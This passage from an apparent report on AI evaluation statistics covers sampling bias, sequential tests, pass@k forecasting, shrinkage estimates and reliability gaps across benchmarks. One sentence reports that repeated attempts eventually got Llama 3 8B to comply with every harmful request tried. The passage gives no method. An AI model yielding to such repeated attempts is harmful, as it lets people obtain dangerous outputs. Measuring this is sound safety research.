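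Using the first results to decide where to add samples can also bias the estimates. Suppose an evaluator draws two samples on a task, and four more only if the first two disagree. If the model's true success rate on the task is 0.8, the observed rate over all the samples averages 0.86, because two early successes end the sampling and are recorded as 100%. If the true rate is 0.2, the observed rate averages 0.14. These errors cancel if the benchmark has as many easy tasks as hard ones, but a strong model's average will be too high. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing all the repeats at random before seeing any results. An evaluator who wants to concentrate on unclear tasks can use the first round only to allocate samples, then calculate the rates from a second round that includes every task.

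### Stopping when the result looks good

Using the results to decide when to stop has a similar effect. Suppose p = 0.5, and an evaluator makes six videos, stops if at least four succeed, and otherwise makes six more. The reported rate will average 0.54, because the evaluator reports a lucky first six as they are but averages an unlucky first six with more data.

Repeatedly testing for a difference between two models raises the chance of declaring a false winner. If two models are equally good and the evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a winner is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%.

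The simplest remedy is to fix the number of samples in advance. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can plan the checks and make each one stricter. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a gap of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each check keeps the overall chance of a false winner at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends sequential tests of this general kind for model evaluation, and argues that they often save enough samples to justify the extra checks.

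*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses a test that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if they stop because the money ran out. The test works like a series of bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that p is at most 0.5, for example, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. If the hypothesis is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, and the evaluator can reject the hypothesis as soon as it does. The drawback of this flexibility is that these bets take eight successes in a row to reach 20, whereas a one-sided test with a fixed number of samples needs only five.

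Sequential tests control the chance of a false conclusion, but the success rate observed when the test stops is still biased. An evaluator who stops early and also wants to publish a success rate should estimate it from new samples.

Stopping early is harmless when it can only count against the model. In a reliability test that requires 59 clean samples, the evaluator can stop at the first failure, because the model has already failed the test. Testing a model with p = 0.8 would then take only five samples on average, which leaves more of the budget for tasks where the model might pass.

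## What a few samples leave unknown about the spread across tasks

Two models can both average 50% even if model A has p = 0.5 on every task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one sample per task, each succeeds on about half of the tasks, and adding more tasks won't tell them apart. With two samples per task, A gets one success and one failure on about half of the tasks, while B never does.

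Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses such pairs to separate the within-task variance q from the between-task variance v. Two samples on a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of tasks with a mixed pair is 2q on average. The two variances add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate across tasks, so subtracting q from that total gives v. Model A has q = 0.25 and v = 0, while model B has q = 0 and v = 0.25.

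Liu applies this to majority voting on questions with two possible answers. If a model has p = 0.7 on every question, the majority of three answers is right 78.4% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. Liu proves that the majority of three answers is more accurate than a single answer whenever two samples per question give one right and one wrong answer more than twice as often as they give two wrong answers.

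However, pairs of answers don't determine how accurate a larger number of votes would be. Suppose both answers are right on 59.5% of questions, both are wrong on 19.5%, and one is right on 21%, for an average of 70%. Liu's formulas put the accuracy of three votes between 66.9% and 77.4%, and the accuracy of unlimited votes between 49% and 91%. The second range is wide because these figures are compatible with a model that always solves 49% of the questions, never solves 9%, and has p very close to 0.5 on the other 42%. Enough votes will get all of that 42% right if p is slightly above 0.5 on those questions, and all of it wrong if p is slightly below.

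### What n samples per task determine

A third sample per task would narrow these ranges, and a fourth would narrow them further, but each adds only one number. With n samples per task, the share of tasks that have c successes is the average over tasks of

(n choose c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c).

Multiplying this out leaves only powers of p up to pⁿ, so the shares depend on the distribution of p only through its first n *moments*, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. These averages are the benchmark's pass^1, pass^2, …, pass^n.

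*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that an evaluator with n samples per task and unlimited tasks can learn the first n moments of the distribution of p exactly, along with any weighted sum of them, such as the average pass@k for k up to n. For every k above n, there are two distributions of p that produce exactly the same counts but different values of pass@k.

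An example with n = 3 shows how this happens. Model C's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Model D has p = 0.5 − 1/√12 ≈ 0.211 on half of the tasks and p = 0.5 + 1/√12 ≈ 0.789 on the other half.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in 3 samples | 25% each | 25% each |
| Tasks with p of at least 0.8 | 20% | none |
| Tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts | 1% | about 2 in 100 billion |

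Three samples per task could not distinguish the two models, even with a million tasks. A fourth sample per task could, because model C would then have exactly two successes on 20% of tasks and model D on 16.7%. Detecting that gap reliably would take about a thousand tasks. Singh and Singh use the same construction with 64 samples per task. One of their two distributions again spreads success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The other has finitely many success probabilities, and its unsolved share eventually shrinks exponentially.

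The broad shape of the distribution is easier to recover. The psychometrician F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s, with people in place of tasks and a short test in place of repeated samples. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) measure the error in an estimated distribution by the average distance probability has to move to turn it into the true one.

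For a plain histogram of observed rates, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If p is 0.5 on every task, for example, a histogram based on 12 samples per task is off by 0.11, however many tasks there are. With enough tasks, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), or about 0.02 for 12 samples.

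Twelve samples on very many tasks can therefore show whether most success probabilities are near 0 and 1 or in the middle. But an error of 0.02 matters a great deal near 0 and 1. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 10% for a task with p = 0.001 and 88% for a task with p = 0.021.

Assumptions can supply the missing information. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that statisticians commonly assume either a beta distribution or a finite number of distinct success probabilities. If the tasks fall into just K groups, each with its own p, then n samples per task determine the groups when n is at least 2K − 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this classical result. Three samples are enough for two groups, and twelve are enough for six. An evaluator who assumed two groups would recover model D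 exactly from the counts above, but would get the same answer if the true model were C, with no sign that it was wrong.

### Why a chart of observed rates is too wide

The second moment already allows a useful correction. The observed rates are more spread out than the true success probabilities, because their variance is about v + q/n rather than v. Tasks with the highest observed rates tend to be easier than average and to have had lucky samples, and the reverse holds for tasks with the lowest rates.

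To estimate the true spread, an evaluator subtracts the sampling noise:

v ≈ (variance of the observed rates) − (average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1)).

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks with 12 samples each, and the observed rates average 0.6 with a variance of 0.06. The average of r(1 − r) is then 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.18, and dividing by 11 gives a noise variance of 0.0164. Subtracting that from 0.06 leaves 0.0436 for v. The correction lowers the standard deviation across tasks from 0.245 to 0.209. With three samples per task, the same v and q would give observed rates with a standard deviation of 0.33. With few tasks, the subtraction can give a negative number, which means noise alone could explain the observed spread.

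Measured differences between two models on individual tasks are also more spread out than the true differences, because each one contains the noise in both models' estimates. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the base and fine-tuned models, an approximate 95% interval for the change excluded zero on 164 of the 507 tasks. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, that would have happened on only about 25 tasks, so most of those changes are real. But the largest measured gains and losses probably still overstate the true changes.

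### Shrinking the estimates towards the average

The same information can improve the estimate for each task. In a *beta-binomial model*, the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, and each task's count of successes follows the coin-flip model given its probability. The beta distribution is a prior like those used for a single task, except that the evaluator estimates it from the benchmark.

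A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). In the example, 0.24/0.0436 = 5.5, so a + b = 4.5, and a mean of 0.6 makes a = 2.7 and b = 1.8. The estimate for a task with c successes in 12 samples is then

(c + 2.7)/(12 + 4.5).

| Successes out of 12 | Observed rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
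| 12 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Each estimate is a weighted average of the task's observed rate and the benchmark's average of 0.6. The task's rate gets a weight of 12/16.5, or 73%, which is also the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between tasks, v/(v + q/n). With three samples per task, the weight would be 40%.

If the assumptions hold, shrinkage reduces the average squared error by 27%. It can also change the ranking of tasks with different numbers of samples. A task with three successes in three samples gets an estimate of 0.76, lower than the 0.83 for a task with eleven in twelve, even though its raw success rate is higher.

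The shrunken estimates vary too little to replace the chart as a picture of the spread. Their standard deviation is 0.178, compared with 0.209 for the true probabilities. Each is a good guess about its own task, but the true probabilities for the hardest and easiest tasks are further from the average than their estimates are.

A beta distribution may also fit badly. If a few tasks are impossible for the model, the method still assigns them a success probability of 0.16. The average p among tasks with twelve successes in twelve samples is the 13th moment of the distribution of p divided by the 12th, and twelve samples per task can't determine that ratio, even with unlimited tasks. An evaluator can instead check the method's predictions for the twelfth sample by grouping tasks by their results on the first eleven and comparing each group's success rate on the twelfth with the predicted rate.

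### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

Benchmark builders sometimes keep only tasks that a current model has failed, so some tasks may be kept because the model was unlucky. If the same model attempts those tasks again, unchanged, its success rate will usually rise. Statisticians call this *regression towards the mean*.

If the builder kept only tasks that the model failed on one sample, the model's expected success rate on a new sample is q/(1 − μ). With success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is (1/6)/(1/2), or one third, even though the model scored 0% on these tasks when the builder chose them. Requiring more failures reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With the same spread, the expected rate after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2), which is 20% for three failures and 7% for twelve.

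Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that questions a model had failed once had true success rates across the whole range from 0 to 1. They also tested how well a single graded answer predicts pass@k on MATH-500. After a failed answer, the predicted pass@k is 0 for every k, although the model would solve many of those questions with more attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error of these predictions rose from 0.054 at k = 1 to 0.154 at k = 64. A predictor that estimated each question's success rate from the model's internal activations had an error of 0.013 at k = 64, so information from outside the samples can help.

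Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a rival is equally good on the whole population of tasks, and the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. On the tasks that the first model failed once, the rival will average about 42%. If the builder compares this with the first model's original score of 0%, the rival looks far better. If the builder runs the first model again on those tasks, it will average about 33%, which narrows the gap to 9 points. This gap is real, because the selected tasks are harder for the first model than for its rival, but it doesn't show that the rival is better in general.

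The effect also appears when evaluators group tasks by an earlier result. Milletarì and Kundu report that some tasks on which their base model had a low success rate moved into a middle range after fine-tuning. Part of this movement would have happened without any training. On a task with p = 0.1, 20 attempts produce at most one success 39% of the time, and another 20 attempts produce two on average. Grouping the tasks by one set of base-model samples and measuring the change from a second set would remove this bias.

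### Forecasting more attempts than anyone has made

The estimators that count groups of samples work only up to k = n, but developers often want to know what would happen with far more attempts. A model that answers millions of requests a day may produce a dangerous output that no test of 20 samples would show. Several teams have therefore tried to forecast pass@k from a few samples.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Many of their results followed the curve

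pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. When pass@k is near 1, the share of unsolved problems is then close to a power of k, so each doubling of the number of attempts reduces it by the same factor. The fit wasn't always good, and they single out MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs, as the worst case.

On any one task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how the average of this chance across tasks can fall more slowly, as a power of k. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks are those with p below roughly 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unsolved share therefore falls in proportion to 1/k^b. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the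 average follows a power law only if p is distributed this way near zero.

This also explained an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, the share of requests it resisted every time fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts they allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution to the tasks' success rates instead of fitting a curve to pass@k. In tests on artificial data, this reduced the relative error in the estimated exponent b by about a factor of ten. They generated the data to follow a power law, so the tests show that the method can estimate the exponent efficiently when a power law holds, but not whether one holds for a real benchmark.

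Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several faults in the usual method of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The pattern at small k may also differ from the pattern at large k. They found that this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, while the method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success at large k.

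Their alternative is the beta-binomial model. They choose the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable, then calculate the share of tasks that k attempts would leave unsolved:

[b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones have failed. The factors rise towards 1 because the tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly hard.

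Kazdan and colleagues also direct new samples to the problems with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest problems determine pass@k at large k. They tested forecasts for k up to 1,000 on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests by comparing them with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

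The 100-task example shows how much such a forecast depends on the assumed distribution. With a = 2.7 and b = 1.8, the formula predicts that 0.9% of tasks will have no success in 12 attempts and 0.005% will have none in 100. But if one of the 100 tasks is impossible, at least 1% will remain unsolved however many attempts are made. At 100 attempts, that is more than 200 times the forecast. The impossible task would be hard to detect from the counts, because the fitted distribution already predicts about one task with no success in 12 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited samples, their forecast may settle on the wrong value if the true distribution isn't a beta distribution.

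### From 16 samples to 1,000 attempts

Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty without assuming any particular distribution. They used the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, and treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p. From these rates, they calculated the success counts that 16 samples per problem would produce if there were unlimited problems of the same kinds. They then found the smallest and largest share of problems that could remain unsolved at k = 1,000 under any distribution that produces those counts.

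| Benchmark and model | Unsolved at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 samples | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 |

A larger ratio can correspond to a smaller difference in pass@1,000. The factor of 2,612 corresponds to a range from 92.5% to 99.997%, less than 8 percentage points, while the factor of 1.5 on CodeContests corresponds to a range from 22% to 50%. A programmer who plans to make 1,000 attempts would care more about the second range. The ratio matters more when each remaining failure has serious consequences.

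With 64 samples per problem, the ranges became very narrow. On MATH, the upper end of each range was only about 3% above the lower end, and on the other two benchmarks the ranges were almost single points. However, these calculations assume that the evaluator knows exactly what share of problems has each number of successes from 0 to 64. Singh and Singh needed high-precision arithmetic to compute the ranges, and a real benchmark of about 130 problems can't measure the shares anywhere near that accurately, so a real evaluation would be much less certain than these ranges suggest.

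The hard problems alone also give no simple way to predict how wide the range will be. Singh and Singh built benchmarks with the same nine hard problems and changed only the 119 easy ones. With 16 samples per problem, the width of the range relative to its lower end varied by a factor of 28 across these benchmarks.

They also tested the beta-binomial forecast, using counts from 64 samples per problem. They adjusted the observed rates slightly to avoid treating problems with no success in 10,000 samples as impossible. This adjustment changes the reference values a little.

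| Benchmark and model | Unsolved at k = 1,000, adjusted data | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 68% | 72% |

On GSM8K the forecast failure rate was about 200 times too low, because one problem had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. No beta distribution describes such a benchmark well. Still, all four forecasts of pass@1,000 were within about 4 percentage points of the adjusted data, close enough for many decisions about how many attempts to make.

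Singh and Singh argue that such a forecast is useful when it predicts results at numbers of attempts that the evaluator held back. They recommend labeling it with the distribution it assumes and publishing it alongside the range that the counts allow, but separately from direct estimates for k up to n. This standard is reasonable because readers who see only a forecast of 99.999% can't tell that the same counts might also fit 99.8%.

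### Bounds from the tasks with no success

Computing the full range requires specialised software, but a wider one takes only a pocket calculator. Let z be the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the expected share of tasks with no success in n samples. For any k of at least n, the share of tasks that k attempts leave unsolved lies between

z^(k/n) and z.

The upper limit holds because extra attempts can't make a solved task unsolved. This limit is exact if the model can never solve a share z of the tasks and always solves the rest. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. The chance that k attempts on a task all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ raised to the power k/n, and the average of such a power is at least the power of the average. The lower limit is exact if every task has the same p.

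Suppose an evaluator tests 62 tasks with 12 samples each and sees no success on ten of them. The estimate of z is 10/62, or 16.1%. For k = 24, the unsolved share is between 0.161² and 0.161, so pass@24 is between 84% and 97%. For k = 120, the lower limit falls to 0.161¹⁰, or about one in 100 million, so pass@120 could be anywhere between 84% and almost 100%.

These limits treat 16.1% as exact. If the tasks are random draws from a population, the Clopper–Pearson interval for z is 8.0% to 27.7%. Using the lower end in the lower limit and the upper end in the upper limit gives a range for the population that has at least 95% coverage:

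| k | pass@k if z is exactly 16.1% | pass@k with the uncertainty in z |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84% | 72% to 92% |
| 24 | 84% to 97% | 72% to 99.4% |
| 120 | 84% to almost 100% | 72% to almost 100% |

The range is based only on the number of tasks with no success. The other counts can narrow it, as in the calculations for 16 samples, but only if there are enough tasks to measure them well.

The same argument works for pass^k with successes in place of failures. Let w be the average of pⁿ, which is the expected share of tasks with a perfect score on n samples. For k of at least n, the chance that k attempts on a task all succeed is pⁿ raised to the power k/n. The average pass^k therefore lies between

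w^(k/n) and w.

The upper limit is exact if the model never fails on a share w of the tasks and always fails on the rest, and the lower limit is exact if p is the same for every task. Thirteen of the 62 tasks in the Veo 3 survey had perfect scores, so we estimate w at 21%. This puts the average pass^24 between 4% and 21%, and the average pass^120 between almost 0 and 21%, before allowing for the error in w. We can't tell from the perfect scores whether the model would never fail on those thirteen tasks or would eventually fail on all of them.

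### Pooled counts and named tasks

The moment limit applies when an evaluator draws tasks at random from a population and uses only the share of tasks with each number of successes. Adding tasks then makes those shares more precise, but only more samples per task can add information about higher moments. An evaluator can take the extra samples on a random subset of tasks, such as 120 samples on each of six tasks, although six tasks would give a very noisy estimate for the population.

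In a fixed list of named tasks, each task has its own p, which the evaluator can estimate as precisely as the budget allows by sampling that task again. Singh and Singh point out that their theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a list. But after twelve failures on a named task, the 95% interval for p still runs from 0 to 26%, so the chance of at least one success in 120 attempts could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

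To measure pass@120 on the 62 named tasks, the evaluator needs more samples only on the ten unsolved tasks, because a single success already means a task counts as solved within 120 attempts. Taking up to 108 more samples on each of those ten requires at most 1,080 samples, compared with 6,696 for all 62 tasks. The evaluator can use fewer by stopping work on each task at its first success, which causes no bias because the result is the same as if every task had received all 120 attempts. For pass^120, the evaluator would return to the tasks with perfect scores and stop at the first failure on each.

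## How often models that can succeed do so every time

Several teams have measured pass^k directly by running models many times on the same tasks. They found large gaps between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time. The size of each gap depends on how many attempts had to succeed and how the team chose its tasks.

### Sixteen right answers to easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of questions that most people find easy. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest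 Questions*).

A model solves a family consistently only if all 16 of its answers are right, four to each of the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4, and it is much stricter than pass^4 on a single prompt.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

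If GPT-6.2 Astra had p = 0.978 on every prompt, it would give 16 right answers only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes cluster in a few families. If attempts are independent, an average of 97.8% allows any family rate from 69% to 97.8%. The rate is lowest if every family has one weak prompt, equally weak in each, and highest if the model always fails 2.2% of the families and never fails the rest.

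According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below the top five models, even though the final set includes only seed questions that at least three of four raters got right. A person with p = 0.908 on every prompt would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. This shows how demanding the rule is, though people's mistakes probably cluster too, so their true family rate could be much higher.

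### How the seed questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The family rates therefore describe simple questions that a model had already answered wrongly, and the rates for simple questions in general are probably higher. For example, if only a tenth of all simple families would pass this filter and a model never failed the rest, a rate of 85.8% on the exam would correspond to 98.6% on all simple families.

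The filter also lets in some easy questions. If all five models had p = 0.99 on a question, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of their 20 attempts would fail. Retesting the same five models would therefore raise their scores on the seed questions through regression towards the mean. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 weren't among the five, so this effect doesn't apply to them directly.

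The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took the top two places on single attempts. They may be better, but using equal numbers of models from each developer would have made the comparison fairer.

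### Business tasks run twenty times

ThinkingBox, the Microsoft benchmark on which Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model, has longer tasks. An agent might have to change a hotel booking or give an employee access to an application. In each attempt, the agent starts with a fresh copy of a database, talks to a simulated user who reveals some facts only when asked, and changes the database's records. Automatic checks then compare the final records with the required result, and the attempt fails if any change is missing or extra.

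On 507 tasks with 20 attempts at each, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% at pass@1 and 47.5% at pass^20, while the open-weight model Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% and 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 led by about 9 points on single attempts and about 30 points when all 20 attempts had to succeed.

Opus 5 succeeded every time on 47.5% of the tasks and had an average success rate of only 36% on the others. Kimi-K3 averaged 48% on the tasks it didn't solve every time, so it had many more tasks than Opus 5 that it could solve but often didn't.

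The published standard errors show the same pattern for models whose pass^20 is missing from the paper's main results. A model's standard error and pass@1 together give an estimate of its within-task variance q, and two attempts at the same task have different results with probability 2q.

| Model | pass@1 | Standard error | Chance that two attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.91 points | 8% |
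| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.63 points | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.03 points | 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.55 points | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 1.56 points | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Kimi-K3's results change between attempts more than three times as often. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for someone who needs predictable results. Retries help Kimi-K3 more, because it is less likely to fail the same task every time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose replies can also change between attempts.

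### The same question to a search assistant

A deployed system shows a smaller gap. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an assistant that searches product documentation before it answers. They ran 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether it found the page they listed as answering the question. It found the page in 61.5% of runs. It found it at least once for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

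The assistant always found the page for about half of the questions and never found it for 30.6%. Results varied on the remaining 18.5%, where it found the page 57% of the time on average. Across all questions, two runs of the same question therefore gave different results at most about 10% of the time.

The answers varied more than that. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to compare every pair of answers to the same question, and about 24% of the pairs differed in content. In 20% of the differing pairs, the two runs first diverged in the number of searches the assistant launched in its first round. For one question about usage reports, it launched four searches in one run and three in another. In 185 pairs, the assistant followed the same steps both times but still made contradictory factual claims.

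Finding the page is also an imperfect measure of success, because the assistant may answer correctly from another page or misread the right one. The search consistently found the page for 50.9% of questions, but the share with consistently correct answers could be higher or lower.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

When attempts at a task are independent, the drop from p to p^k follows from arithmetic alone, without a separate defect called inconsistency. A task with p = 0.9 has a pass^20 of 12%, and p must be about 0.995 for pass^20 to reach 90%. Tasks with p equal to 0 or 1 show no drop.

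The arithmetic can't tell us how p varies across tasks. The table compares the measured rates with those for a model that has the same p on every task.

| System | Attempts that must succeed | One attempt | All attempts, equal p | All attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, easy questions | 16 | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
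| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 20 | 57.4% | 0.0015% | 17.6% |
| Documentation assistant | 10 | 61.5% | 0.8% | 50.9% |

Every system succeeded on all its attempts at a task far more often than it would if every task had the same success rate. Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row, whereas raising its average success rate to the 20th power predicts that it would almost never do so.

The gap also grows with the number of attempts that must succeed, so gaps from different studies aren't directly comparable. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on operations research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs and 14 in all three. The gap would probably have been wider over twenty runs.

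The chance that two runs differ is easier to compare across studies because it doesn't depend on how many attempts each study made. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 web development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same coding model ran twice at temperature zero. For another model, 12.7% of 820 tasks switched. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle physics software, ten models attempted 28 tasks five times each. The result stayed the same in all five runs for 82.5% of the 280 combinations of model and task, including those where the model failed every time.

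The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time also depends on what counts as a success. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.7-Max worked three times on each of 43 software development cases. It met 68.4% of the individual requirements at least once and 33.2% every time, a gap of 35 points. For whole cases, which count as successes only if every requirement is met, the figures were 9.3% and 4.7%. This gap is smaller because the model rarely completed a whole case, so it isn't evidence of greater consistency.

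In the same study, the automatic judge caused only a small part of the variation in scores. It graded one fixed set of programs three times, and the scores for a case varied about 3.7 times as much between runs of the agent as between gradings of the same program.

### Does reliability improve more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over these two years while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard repeats this conclusion in its *Key Findings*. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

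Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2r − 1)², where r is the observed success rate on a task. Five runs can produce only three values:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

A model that always fails a task gets the same perfect outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. This is a sensible definition of consistency, since a user can learn to avoid tasks that an agent never completes. But a large improvement can lower the score. Suppose an old model's probability of success is 0.1 on every task and a new one's is 0.6. With unlimited runs, outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.04, while pass^5 rises from 0.001% to 7.8%.

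With unlimited runs, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4q, so the ThinkingBox results provide a test on other data. Pass@1 there more than doubled from 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.5% for Opus 5, but their published standard errors imply that outcome consistency rose only from about 0.77 to 0.84. By this measure, reliability improved less than accuracy, but largely because Opus 4.6 already scored well by failing the same tasks every time. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 7 points lower than GPT-5.4's, but its outcome consistency was higher, at about 0.86 compared with 0.61.

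On the leaderboard, smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their results more variable. That may be true, but the formula gives a small model a perfect consistency score on every task that is far too hard for it, which could explain the finding too. Comparing pass^5 as well would help separate the two explanations.

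Accuracy and consistency aren't fully independent either, because a model with an average success rate of μ must have an outcome consistency of at least (2μ − 1)². At 95% accuracy, consistency must be at least 0.81, but at 50% it can be anything from 0 to 1. Consistency must therefore approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%, even if it hardly changes while accuracy rises from 20% to 60%.

Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score. The overall score is the average of scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent predicts its own success. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the sequence and mix of actions, and the use of resources such as money and time. An agent that always succeeds therefore loses points if it takes a different route each time, though this variation matters much less to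 a customer who only wants a refund than to an auditor.

Improvement was also slow partly because most models scored close to the maximum on tests with faulty tools and changed data formats, which left those parts of the score little room to rise.

The settings may also have favoured some models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't change it on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models ran at their default settings, which may have made their results more variable than those of older models. They were still generally more reliable than the others, so the difference in settings can't explain the whole pattern. There were also only 26 τ-bench tasks, so the standard error of a model's outcome consistency on new tasks of that kind could be almost 0.1, which is too large to track small improvements from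 one model to the next.

The evidence that agents often fail at tasks they can do is strong because it comes from several benchmarks and a deployed product. The claim that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy is weaker because it depends on how one defines reliability and combines its components. Reporting pass@1 and pass^k on the same tasks for successive models would test this claim more directly.

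### Longer tasks

An agent that needs more steps has more chances to make a fatal mistake. If it has an independent 1% chance of making one at each step, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and an 80-step task 45% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 55% on the 20-step task and 9% on the 80-step task.

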